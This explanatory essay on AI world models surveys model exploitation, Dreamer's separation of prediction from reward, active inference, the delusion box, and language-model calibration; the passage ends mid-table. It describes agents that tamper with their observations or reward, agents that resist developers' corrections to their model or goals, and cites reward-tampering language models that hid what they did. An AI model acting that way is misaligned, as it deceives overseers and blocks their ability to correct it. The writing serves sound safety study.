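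Suppose a gamble returns 10 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise, for an expected return of 1.9. The best model under this objective weights each outcome by its probability times its return, which is 0.1 × 10 = 1 for winning and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for losing. It therefore assigns winning a probability of 1/1.9, or about 53%. If that probability is used as a forecast, the expected return comes out at about 5.7.

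The agent still makes the right choice, because its training reward includes a correction. For each outcome, it receives the logarithm of the return plus the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the model's probability. Both outcomes of the gamble then score ln 1.9 ≈ 0.64, the logarithm of the true expected return. In longer tasks, the objective never exceeds the logarithm of the true expected return, so a policy that does well under it will also do well in reality. The agent must estimate the correction with a classifier that distinguishes real events from those the model generates, and the guarantee holds only if the classifier is optimal.

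This resembles conditioning on success, except that the likelihood of success is proportional to the return itself rather than to its exponential. That change stops the agent from being risk-seeking but leaves the model just as unsuited to answering questions. A manager who used it to estimate how often the gamble wins would get 53% instead of 10%. An agent can therefore make good decisions with a dishonest world model if something else in its design compensates for the error.

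### Plans that find the model's errors

Reward can also distort an agent's expectations when its world model was trained only to predict. Suppose ten routes all take 30 minutes, and the model's estimate for each is off by a random amount, typically about 3 minutes. The estimates are right on average, but the planner picks the route with the lowest one, which averages about 25.4 minutes, and the trip still takes 30. With 100 routes, the lowest estimate averages about 22.5 minutes, so better search increases the error in the estimate for the chosen route. The planner could correct for this by adjusting its estimates toward the average if it had a measure of how noisy they were, but a learned model often doesn't provide a reliable one.

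Researchers call the problem model exploitation, and *RENEW* (2026) describes it as the central vulnerability of model-based reinforcement learning. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it rates one policy above another that is actually better. When the agent can adjust its policy continuously, the model is always exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly, rates them all as equally good, or they are all equally good in reality. The proof looks at small changes to a policy. If some change improves the policy according to the model but worsens it in reality, the model is exploitable. If no policy has such a change, then apart from the all-equal cases, the model must rank every policy correctly. The result still holds if we consider only policies that are close to the best.

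A ranking error matters little if the policies are almost equally good, so the paper also asks when large errors are impossible. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the model's worst error about what any action leads to, measured as the largest gap in the probability of any set of outcomes. The model and reality can't disagree by more than ε in opposite directions about two policies if the agent's effective planning horizon, in steps, is at most

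$$H=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Making the model 100 times more accurate extends it to only 101 steps. This is a worst-case guarantee, so a planner may do much better, but the worst error over every situation is hard to measure. This is also why a good average prediction score is weak evidence that a long plan will work.

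The standard remedy is to penalize uncertainty. Suppose the model expects a familiar road to take 30 minutes, give or take 1, and an untried shortcut to take 26, give or take 6. If the planner adds the uncertainty to the estimate, the familiar road counts as 31 minutes and the shortcut as 32, so it takes the familiar road. A stricter method, MOReL, plans in a pessimistic version of the model where highly uncertain steps lead to a state the agent can't leave, according to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*. Other methods instead send the agent toward what it is unsure about, which makes sense when it can safely try the shortcut and use the result to correct the model.

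The planner should apply this kind of caution when choosing a route and leave the prediction unchanged. It can still report the predicted 26 minutes for the shortcut, just as a walker can jump away from a stick without thinking it is a snake. If the developers instead trained the model to predict 32 minutes, it would give everyone a pessimistic estimate. The penalty also depends on how well uncertainty is estimated. If the model is confidently wrong about the shortcut, the planner will apply no penalty.

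### Preferences written as predictions

Active inference, a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, doesn't separate an agent's goals from its world model. It builds on the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when a prediction fails. The theory adds that an animal can also remove the error by acting to make the prediction come true. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher whom Filan interviewed in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, is sympathetic to this approach but thinks some of its claims may be too ambitious.

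Someone who predicts that they will soon be holding a cup of tea, but isn't holding one, can remove the error by revising the prediction or picking up the cup. By default, a system that works this way would mostly try to make its surroundings more predictable, as a forecaster that can influence outcomes does to improve its score. The theory gives the system goals through "fixed priors", which are predictions that evidence can't change. If an animal's brain permanently predicts a healthy body temperature and the animal gets cold, the error persists until the animal warms up. Over a lifetime, the brain learns further predictions that serve these few, such as a person's prediction that they will be wearing a jacket outside, and these work like goals too.

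Filan objects that beliefs and desires differ in their direction of fit, and asks why a person who only needs to see a hand holding a cup doesn't look at a picture of one. Kulveit replies that the difference lies at the edge of the system, not deep in the brain, because muscles can contract to match a prediction but the receptors in the eye can't. He adds that a static picture wouldn't fit the rest of what a person perceives, but a good enough illusion fools people. In the rubber hand experiments, an experimenter strokes a person's hidden real hand and a visible fake one at the same time. The person begins to treat the fake hand as their own and reacts if someone attacks it.

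Kulveit also accepts that this theory implies some wishful thinking by default. For example, someone who hopes to see a friend may mistake a stranger for that friend. Kulveit thinks this difficulty telling wishes from expectations could explain many biases psychologists have listed separately.

This is a reasonable defense of active inference as a theory of people, but it makes the theory a poor guide to building a machine with an honest world model. Suppose a system's fixed prior for body temperature is 37°C and its sensors indicate 35°C. If it averages the two, it will estimate 36°C. The more weight it gives the prior, the harder it will work to warm up, and the less accurately it will perceive how cold it is. A thermostat avoids this by storing the target and the reading as separate numbers. Kulveit describes action as inferring where the muscles will probably be, given that the hand ends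 up holding the cup. This is again inference from success, so Levine's repair would apply. The system would use the assumed success to infer its own movements, but not to change its estimate of anything else.

The evidence from people is mixed. In the experiments on anxiety and wishful thinking, participants misread threatening patterns but not promising ones. If goals shaped perception in general, hoping for a gain should also have caused misreadings.

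### Keeping the policy's gradients out of the model

The alternative is to train the model only to predict and to prevent the policy's training from changing it. The best-known example is Dreamer, a series of agents. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, which has three neural networks called the world model, the critic and the actor. The world model learns from recorded experience to predict observations, rewards and whether an episode continues. It then generates imagined sequences, from which the critic learns how much reward to expect and the actor learns which actions lead to more reward. The world model's loss has no term for the actor's performance. Recent accounts describe the same division. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the world model learns from real data, and the actor and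 critic learn from imagined data. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls the world model's representation "task-agnostic".

The delivery planner shows why the division matters. If its model assigns probability *w* to clear roads, the imagined reward for a short promise is 10*w* − 20(1 − *w*) = 30*w* − 20. If training could adjust *w* to increase this reward, it would push *w* to 1, and no late van would correct it because the deliveries are imagined. Subtracting *k* times the expected Brier penalty for wrong predictions would only reduce *w* to 0.6 + 15/*k*. With *k* = 100, *w* settles at 0.75, which is high enough for the planner to make short promises that lose money on average. Blocking the gradient from the imagined reward leaves *w* at 0.6.

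*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, which combines these functions in one large network. The network first learns to predict video. It then learns from recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft to predict their actions and rewards for a given task. Finally, it trains on gameplay it generates itself. Only the small parts of the network that choose actions and estimate values change during this last stage, so changing the rewards there can't affect its predictions about the game.

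The parts of the network that predict the next video frame also can't read the inputs that specify the task, only the actions. Otherwise the model could learn that a player told to find a diamond tends to find one, and predict a diamond whatever the player did.

The other precaution is to have the model learn to predict the game only from randomly sampled sequences, "to avoid optimistic generations". These make up half of the data in Dreamer 4's second stage, and the other half shows players completing one of the tasks. For the delivery planner, the equivalent mistake would be to mix ordinary days with days when a short promise succeeded. If the roads are clear on 60% of ordinary days and on all of the successful ones, an even mixture would teach the planner that the probability of clear roads is 0.8. Selecting the data for success has the same effect as conditioning on success, even without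 an explicit inference step.

Dreamer 4 performs well despite this separation. It learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft, without playing the game itself. Hafner and colleagues tested it in 1,000 hour-long episodes. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of them and found a diamond in 0.7%. It was the first agent to find a diamond without practicing in the real game. An agent that used a pretrained vision-language model to imitate the players made the pickaxe in 11% of episodes.

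Hafner and colleagues also had a person attempt 16 tasks, such as building a wall, inside each world model to check whether it responded correctly. The person could complete 14 of them in Dreamer 4 but only 5 in Oasis, an earlier model. After the person had placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to add large structures that nobody had built. Hafner and colleagues see this as a failure to understand the game. It may also happen because people who start a wall usually finish it. If so, a model trained purely on prediction can still be biased toward the outcomes that people in its training data were trying to achieve.

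In his 2022 essays on brain-like AI, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes a similar division in the brain. In his account, the cortex learns a world model from its prediction errors, while older structures, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, supply the reward signals that train a separate judgment of how good a thought or plan is. People can still think wishfully, because that judgment influences which thoughts they pursue and what they pay attention to. Byrnes and Kulveit would both expect wishful thinking, so observing it doesn't show which of them is right. The difference still matters to a designer because, if Byrnes is right, the bias comes from what the system looks at, and better control of its attention and data could reduce it.

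### What still leaks through

Information about reward can enter a world model even when the policy's gradients are blocked. Dreamer's world model predicts rewards, and the gradients from reward prediction shape the same internal representation it uses to predict everything else. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) reports that stopping these gradients in the second version of Dreamer improved the agent on 15 Atari games, made it worse on 22 and left it unchanged on 18. Reward prediction seems to matter more when the model has fewer other things to learn from. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) presents a variant that doesn't reconstruct images. On Crafter, a survival game, the variant's score fell from 16.2% to 12.7% when these gradients were blocked.

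This leak is fairly harmless because the model is predicting rewards that really occurred, so overestimating them raises its loss like any other error. But training also favors representing whatever affects rewards, so the model may contain a lot of detail about the road surface and little about the people who live beside the road. Its gaps then depend on the agent's goals even if no probability is distorted, as they do when an agent uses its goals to choose which evidence to collect.

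Gradients from values and actions are riskier. *Combining Reconstruction and Contrastive Methods for Multimodal Representations in RL* (2023) blocks them but compares its method with one that lets the critic update the representation. Dreamer 4 uses most of the same network to predict the game and to imitate players, so imitation changes the weights behind its predictions, though training on video continues at the same time. Hafner and colleagues note that training the whole network during the final stage brings small additional benefits, but developers would then have to keep applying the prediction losses to preserve what the model had learned. They chose to freeze the model mainly because that needs less computation, and a developer with more computing power could reasonably choose otherwise.

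A policy can still exploit a frozen model. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes methods that learn in imagination as highly sensitive to the model's accuracy. Dreamer 4's training therefore penalizes a policy for acting very differently from the recorded players. Like MuZero's preference for familiar actions, this keeps the policy in situations similar to the model's training data, but it also limits how far the policy can improve on the players.

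Reward is harder to keep out of the choice of data. An agent that gathers its own experience mostly sees the results of actions it prefers, and He and colleagues found that MuZero's predictions were worst for the actions it avoided. Using a fixed set of recordings removes the agent's influence, but the data still reflects the goals of the people recorded. Having the agent take some random actions to collect training data for the model would help, but it would reduce reward and sometimes safety. A more capable agent might also choose its actions to control what its model learns, which is a form of deliberate tampering.

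Developers bring reward back in when they decide which design to keep. Suppose the firm trains ten world models with different random errors, trains a policy in each, and keeps the pair with the highest profit. If it measures profit inside each model, it will tend to keep the most optimistic one. Measuring profit on real deliveries prevents that, but it doesn't select for accuracy either, since all credences below the planner's threshold lead to the same promises. The firm could instead choose the model by its prediction score on days when the planner didn't influence where the vans went. It might then have to accept lower profits because, as Eysenbach and colleagues point out, the model that predicts best doesn't always produce the best policy.

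## Agents that interfere with their own evidence

Blocking gradients stops reward from changing a world model directly, but an agent can still change the evidence the model learns from. It might avoid places where it expects bad news, cover a sensor or edit a log. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on what its goals refer to and which beliefs it uses to judge its plans.

### An agent made of two parts

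*Subsystem Alignment* (2018), a post by Demski and Garrabrant for the research institute MIRI, gives the example of an agent with an epistemic part, which seeks accurate beliefs, and an instrumental part, which seeks results. The instrumental part tracks its success through the epistemic part's beliefs, so it can raise its measured success by getting better results or by making the epistemic part believe that it has. If a delivery firm built its planner this way, the instrumental part could deliver parcels on time, or it could set back the clocks in the vans so that late deliveries were recorded as on time.

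Whether the trick with the clocks works depends on which part is more capable. A strong epistemic part would detect the mismatch between the clocks and the customers' complaints, while a weak one would conclude that deliveries had improved. Demski and Garrabrant call a design robust to relative scale if it doesn't rely on its parts being similarly powerful. Generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fake images and another tries to tell them from real ones, lack this property. Training can fail if either network gets too far ahead, because there is nothing left to learn from. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an agent shouldn't depend on outsmarting its own parts unless its designers have a strong account of why it always can.

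Strengthening the epistemic part is also risky. In a comment on the post, Garrabrant describes an extreme case in which this part briefly accepts less accurate beliefs to trick the rest of the agent into giving it more control. It then uses that control to make the world easier to predict, much as a forecaster graded on accuracy may prefer a guaranteed bank run to an uncertain escape from one. Garrabrant adds that nobody would build an epistemic part with this goal. A more realistic goal would be beliefs that fit the world better than any slightly different beliefs would, which is close to the state standard.

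Demski and Garrabrant also caution that real agents may not divide into two smaller agents with their own goals. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says the bigger flaw in the example is that the epistemic part can't see what the agent does. If it knew the agent had just set back the clocks, it could correct for that.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study single agents that can tamper with their own observations. Every observation passes through a "delusion box" between the agent and the world, and the agent can program the box to replace the observation with any other. They compare four agents that differ only in what they value. All four are versions of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and would need unlimited computing power.

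| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward signal that is part of its observations | Yes, to show itself the maximum reward |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that indicate it has reached a goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to produce a sequence that is easy to predict |
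| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Not consistently, because its own fakes teach it little |

The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't have to be sure that the box exists. Let *P* be its credence that it does, and let *r̄* be the average reward it expects without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. If it tries the box, it expects at least *P*. If it doesn't, it expects at most *P* × *r̄* + (1 − *P*), since no reward can exceed 1. It will therefore use the box once

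$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that averages 0.6 by honest work switches by the time its credence passes 0.71, and one that averages 0.9 switches by the time its credence passes 0.91. The goal-seeking agent may switch at a much lower credence. Its utility halves with every step it takes, so if real success takes ten steps and faking it takes three, it prefers the box once its credence exceeds 1/128.

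Any of these agents can use the box without forming a false belief. The reinforcement-learning agent can fake its reward and leave its other observations alone, so it can keep learning about the world while knowing exactly where its reward comes from. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents replace their observations of the world, so they can no longer observe it. The prediction-seeking agent is the hardest case for anyone who hopes a goal of accuracy will keep a world model honest, because it predicts almost perfectly, but only a sequence it wrote itself.

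Ring and Orseau conclude that the knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI. However, an agent that pursues knowledge above everything else has other faults. In another comment on *Subsystem Alignment*, David Manheim gives the example of a self-driving car that doesn't know how badly it would injure a pedestrian at 35 miles per hour, and shouldn't gather data to find out.

### Utility over the modeled world

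A different repair keeps the agent's ordinary goals but changes what they refer to. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, introduces it with his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about how they are rather than about what he sees. He proposes that an agent first infer a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then calculate utility from the states in that model. If *h* is the agent's history of actions and observations, *q* its model and *z* a possible history of the model's hidden states, the utility is

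$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent can see a switch that is on or off and tries to match its next position. The switch is set to a random position every fourth step and otherwise stays put. If the agent watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, so it averages 0.875. If it replaces its view of the switch with faked observations, it soon loses track of the position and averages 0.5.

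| The agent's score depends on | Watching the switch | Faking the view |
|---|---|---|
| Whether its guess matches what it sees | 0.875 | 1 |
| Whether its guess matches the switch in its model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

An agent scored on what it sees can show itself a picture of the switch that always agrees with its guess. An agent scored on its model of the switch gains nothing from this, because it infers the model from its actions as well as its observations and so knows that it made the picture. This repair adds the inference from actions that Shah found missing from the two-part agent.

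The agent keeps watching because it needs the evidence to act well. But Hibbard points out that in a deterministic world, once the agent has an accurate model, it can predict the switch forever without looking, so it no longer loses anything by covering its view.

The designer also has to specify the utility before the agent has learned the model. Hibbard suggests writing a description, such as a person's name and photograph, that the agent later matches to something in its model, though he acknowledges that nothing may match. *The Pointers Problem* treats this matching as the hard part, because what people value depends on hidden variables in their own models of the world. The delivery firm wants parcels to reach customers, but its planner may have learned a single variable for both "the parcel arrived" and "the driver scanned the parcel". If the firm attaches utility to that variable, the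 planner can satisfy its goal by having drivers scan parcels that are still in the van.

Daniel Dewey proposed another alternative to reward in 2011. As Hibbard describes it, the agent has a pool of possible utility functions and learns from experience how much weight to give each. The designer doesn't have to specify one correct goal in advance, but the agent's goal then depends on what it learns.

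### Diagrams of reward and belief tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal diagrams to work out what an agent has reason to influence. Arrows in these diagrams run from cause to effect. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to its reward, and even then the agent may have no such reason.

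Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the program that calculates reward from tampering with the information the program receives. In their example of the first kind, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The program wrongly rewards rocks, and a user will correct it if the agent passes by. The agent can also change the program by stepping on certain tiles. An agent that maximizes the reward it will receive makes the program reward both rocks and diamonds, and then collects both.

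The solution is for the agent to judge its plans by its current reward function. It then gains nothing directly by rewriting the function, because it doesn't use the new version to evaluate its current plan. Everitt and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an agent that could tamper with its beliefs. For example, the planner might be able to either improve its routes, so that 80 of 100 parcels arrive on time, or edit its records, so that 60 arrive on time but it later believes that all 100 did.

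| How the planner judges the plan | Improve the routes | Edit the records |
|---|---|---|
| By what it now expects to happen | 80 | 60 |
| By what it will later believe happened | 80 | 100 |

The two rows correspond to different formulas. If *b* is a belief the agent might hold later, the formulas are

$$\text{Present beliefs: } \sum_s P(s\mid plan)\,U(s) \qquad \text{Future beliefs: } \sum_b P(b\mid plan)\sum_s b(s)\,U(s)$$

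Everitt and colleagues (2019) find that none of the agents they analyze has an incentive to tamper with its beliefs, because they all use the first formula. A diagram supports this for one type of tampering, in which the agent changes the information it will have at the next step. That information affects later rewards only through the agent's next action, so the agent's only reason to change it is to make it more informative.

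This result applies to an agent that includes both the world model and the part that chooses actions. If we count only the part that chooses actions as the agent, the model becomes part of its environment, and the agent may well exploit the model's errors. Everitt and colleagues consider this relatively benign because an agent that fools itself usually becomes ineffective. That makes dangerous plans somewhat less worrying, but it doesn't help someone who wants to consult the model.

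Experiments with language models have so far produced more evidence about reward tampering than about beliefs. Anthropic reports that models which tampered with their reward didn't always tell the user and sometimes tried to hide it. A model that hides what it did probably represents it correctly, so these results are better evidence of dishonest reports than of a dishonest world model.

### Why an agent might protect its model

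These results support an argument that some agents would protect their world models without valuing accuracy for its own sake:

1. The agent cares about how the world will be, not about what it will observe or believe.
2. It judges each plan by its present beliefs and present goals.
3. It will use its future model to choose its future actions.
4. By its present beliefs, a corrupted model would lead it to choose worse actions.
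5. So it expects to do worse if its model is corrupted, and it has reason to prevent that.

The delivery planner can calculate how much it would lose by rigging the map's traffic light. As before, a short promise gains 10 on clear roads and loses 20 on jammed ones, and a long promise always gains 2. The roads are clear on 60 of 100 mornings. The light is green on 50 of those mornings and on 10 of the 40 jammed ones. If the planner makes the short promise on green and the long promise on red, it expects to gain 3.8 per order. Suppose it could rig the light to stay green and then forget doing so. It would then make the short promise every morning, with a credence of 0.83 in clear roads and an expected gain of 5 per order. But given its present beliefs, the planner expects those promises to lose 2 per order on average, so it leaves the light alone.

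The argument doesn't weaken as the agent becomes more capable, since a more capable agent would see the loss more clearly. Hibbard proves a related result, that an agent that rewrites itself only when it expects a strict improvement will never change its utility function. The proof assumes that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program.

Everitt and colleagues similarly assume that the world model is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If the firm scraps planners that sound doubtful, or if customers can tell what the planner believes, the planner's beliefs also affect the world in other ways, and a false belief may help it achieve its goal. The second premise also excludes many agents. Everitt and colleagues discuss agents that plan with a model, and they note that the question may be more subtle for agents that learn without one, by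 repeating whatever brought reward.

### Errors the agent already has

An agent that protects its model also preserves any mistakes in it. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that an agent that cares about the world it models needs an accurate model. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

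Suppose the planner's credence in clear roads is 0.99 when it should be 0.6, and the firm offers to replace its model with a correct one. At 0.99, the planner expects to gain 9.7 from each short promise. With the corrected model, it would make long promises, which gain only 2. The planner expects the correction to reduce its gain by 7.7 per order, so it has reason to resist. In fact, the correction would turn an average loss of 2 per order into a gain of 2. An agent can resist a correction that it expects to worsen its decisions, even if it accepts free evidence that it expects to be informative.

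A 2021 revision of the paper by Everitt and colleagues examines this choice. An agent that considers how a changed model would alter its later actions may try to preserve its current model. An agent that plans as if its current model would guide all its future actions has no reason to preserve that model, so its developers can correct it. But the agent also has no reason to protect the model from accidents.

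The rocks and diamonds example shows the same trade-off with goals. An agent that judges plans by its present reward function and foresees the user's correction avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that ignores how the correction will change its later behavior doesn't avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds as intended. The second design seems safer for a model that still contains errors, if the developers themselves can protect the model from tampering.

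Hibbard separates learning from planning in another way. An agent has to learn a better predictive model by looking back at its history, because looking forward to compare the new model with its existing one would mean relying on the existing one. Such an agent updates its model by a fixed rule and only then uses it to choose actions. The planner therefore can't block ordinary learning, though it can still block repairs from outside.

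### Goals that depend on the agent's own estimates

The first premise fails if the agent's goal is whatever it comes to believe its goal is. Armstrong (2015) warns in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent that learns its values while working has many chances to influence what it learns. Its current values guide its actions, and those actions affect the evidence about its future values.

Suppose the planner must learn whether a customer prefers morning or evening delivery. A morning delivery is worth 6 if the customer prefers mornings, an evening delivery is worth 10 if the customer prefers evenings, and the wrong choice is worth nothing. The planner is 70% confident that the customer prefers mornings. It can ask a fair question, which reveals the truth, or a leading question, which always gets the answer "evening".

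| What the planner's goal refers to | Fair question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| The preference it will record | 7.2 | 10 |
| The preference the customer has | 7.2 | 3 |

The first goal gives the planner a reason to corrupt the evidence, even though it predicts outcomes with its present beliefs. Under the second, the customer's preference is a fixed fact that the planner can learn about but not change, so it has no reason to ask the leading question. Everitt and colleagues, following work by Armstrong and others, classify this second design as an "uninfluenceable" learning process. In another version, the agent pursues the goal it would have learned if it had followed a safe, fixed policy, which resembles scoring an oracle on answers that nobody reads.

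The second design relies on the designer's assumptions about how answers relate to preferences, because the planner never observes the true preference and so can't learn from its data how reliable the answers are. If the designer specifies that leading questions are as reliable as fair ones, the planner will rely on misleading answers while trying to serve the customer. It also still has a reason to seek more information, which could lead to forceful interrogation.

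Value learners can also have an incentive to corrupt their reward signal. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an agent that treats reward as evidence about its utility function instead of as the thing to maximize. The design also constrains the agent's actions to remove the incentive to corrupt that evidence.

### Evidence the agent never collects

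An agent can also keep a false belief without tampering with anything. Ring and Orseau describe an agent whose only goal is for its program to survive unchanged. Whenever it tries a certain action, the environment deletes the program for one step and then restores it. After this happens a few times, the agent never takes that action again. If the action later becomes safe, the agent won't find out.

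The agent's credences may follow the evidence perfectly, and avoiding the action may be the best decision given those credences. The self-protection argument doesn't help, because the agent doesn't expect to gain from the missing evidence. Hibbard's agents initially avoid this problem through a training period in which their only aim is to learn about the environment. He suggests that in many real settings they should keep returning to that aim, perhaps whenever their predictions become less accurate. The developer then decides how much the agent explores, so the agent's confidence in a mistaken model can't stop it from looking for errors.

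### Hypotheses that gain weight by changing events

A world model can contain many competing hypotheses, and the competition can favor one that makes the whole model less accurate. The self-protection argument doesn't account for this because it treats the model as a single thing that serves the whole agent. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis gains weight when it assigned a higher probability to what happened than its rivals did.

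Suppose the planner runs two forecasting programs, A and B, with equal weights. Each also writes comments in a log that the staff read. On an ordinary day, both give a probability of 0.9 to what happens, so their weights stay at 0.5. If A's comments make traffic easier for both to predict, raising the 0.9 to 0.99, the weights still don't change. But suppose A's comments lead the staff to close a depot, an event to which A gave a probability of 0.9 and B only 0.01. The new weight of A is

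$$\frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.01}\approx 0.99$$

The planner as a whole had given the closure a probability of 0.455, so its logarithmic penalty was 0.79, compared with 0.11 on an ordinary day. Program A gained almost all the weight by causing an event that the planner predicted badly. It need not have planned this, because any program whose comments cause surprises that only it predicts will gain weight in the same way.

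A hypothesis can't interfere with its own evidence if it is only a statement about the world, as it is in probability theory. It must be a running program that can affect events while learning continues, which is impossible when training uses a fixed set of past data. It is unclear how far the problem extends to neural networks, because gradient descent adjusts one network instead of reweighting a list of separate programs. Parts of a large network may compete in a similar way, and a related objection to pure predictors is that training could produce a hidden optimizer.

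An agent that cares about the world would have reason to prevent this if it noticed, but the reweighting happens in its learning rule, outside the plans it evaluates. Its developers could stop the staff from reading the log, although the forecasts can also influence events if people act on them. A more thorough remedy is to update the weights only on outcomes that neither the comments nor the forecasts could have affected.

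## What training does to the beliefs and claims of language models

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train the same network to give answers that people or automatic checks reward. The first stage penalizes wrong predictions, while the second can reward convenient claims. It is hard to tell whether the second stage also changes the model's beliefs, because most evidence about them comes from its output.

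### When a language model has beliefs

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that a language model might represent which sentences are true because this helps it predict text. Some researchers doubt that language models have beliefs, since a model only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it achieves the goal. For example, natural selection favored people who reproduced, and people track the truth in many areas as a byproduct.

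The usual ways of measuring how strongly a person believes something don't work on a model. Researchers can pay a person according to a proper scoring rule, but a model can't collect the money and may not care about it. Researchers can, however, read and change every number inside a model. They often use a probe, a small separate program that learns to tell from the model's internal activity whether the sentence the model is reading is true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a probe has found something like a belief.

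| Standard | What the internal signal must do |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Match the facts on questions where the model should know the answer |
| Coherence | Stay consistent when a sentence is reworded, negated or combined with others |
| Uniformity | Work the same way across different subjects |
| Use | Influence what the model outputs |

Each standard is a matter of degree, and meeting one is not enough. Some early probes, trained only for accuracy, were right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had found something that merely accompanied truth in the original sentences. To test whether the model uses a signal, researchers can change the signal for "Paris is in France" from true to false and see whether the model then denies the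 statement.

The accuracy standard makes convenient beliefs harder to study. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but rejected this because reasonableness is much harder to test. Researchers therefore have to find the signal for truth using settled facts and then apply it to questions where a reward may have favored one answer. This works only if the signal is uniform. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence that it isn't, since it seems to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

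A signal that met all four standards could show whether training changed a model's belief or only its statements. Suppose reward training makes a model praise a product that it used to criticize. If the signal still marks the product as bad, and the model still avoids it when choosing for a customer, only the statements have changed. If the signal and the choices have changed too, training has changed the belief, and someone would have to check whether the training contained any evidence that the product was good.

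### What prediction rewards

Pretraining, the first stage, minimizes the logarithmic penalty on text that already exists, so a model gains nothing by overstating a probability. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why this should keep a model roughly calibrated. If the responses the model rates above some threshold probability hold 80% of its total probability but make up only 70% of the text, training can lower the penalty by scaling their probabilities down. The penalty is lowest only when the two shares match. This argument covers a single threshold, so it doesn't establish full calibration. It also concerns calibration to the text, including the text's errors.

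Even a calibrated model will state falsehoods, so a false statement from one is poor evidence of a false belief. Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday. The model may spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, which accurately reflects its lack of information. But it generates text by drawing from its probabilities, so it states one date as fact. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary facts like these, a calibrated model's error rate is at least about the share of facts that appear only once in training. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

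### Calibration after reinforcement learning

Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. After pretraining, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the answer options closely matched how often those options were correct. They matched less well after reinforcement learning.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured a different kind of confidence. They asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer questions and state its confidence in each answer. The table gives the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, so 0 is perfect. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several passages. The last column is for a training method the paper proposes.

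| Test questions | Before reinforcement learning | Reward for correct answers only | Same reward with a Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, after training on HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other sets, after training on HotpotQA | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Math, after training on math | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Five other sets, after training on math | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The model's stated confidence was already inaccurate before reinforcement learning. Pretraining scores the probabilities a model assigns to words, which doesn't teach it to state accurately how likely its answers are to be correct.

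Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the error on HotpotQA questions, the kind used in training, because the model got more answers right, not because it lowered its stated confidence. The model answered 63% of these questions correctly, so stating 100% confidence every time would have given an error of 0.37, which is what Damani and colleagues measured. The same calculation gives the measured 0.46 on the six other sets, where the model was right 54% of the time. The model therefore seems to have stated near certainty on all the sets.

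At least part of the problem was in the trained model's reports, because the model had better information about its answers than its stated confidence reflected. One measure of this is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. On HotpotQA, the model's stated confidence scored 0.50, while the probabilities it had given to the words of its answers scored 0.72. In math, its stated confidence scored 0.47, those probabilities scored 0.52, and a probe of its internal activity scored 0.65.

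### Claims that stop following beliefs

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared beliefs with claims more directly. The paper uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth. In the experiment, a shopping assistant helps a customer who wants a product with a certain feature. The assistant's data show that the cheapest product has the feature, show that it lacks the feature, or don't include this information. The table shows how often the assistant, a version of Llama-3-8b, claimed that the product had the feature, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded user satisfaction.

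| What the assistant's data say | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
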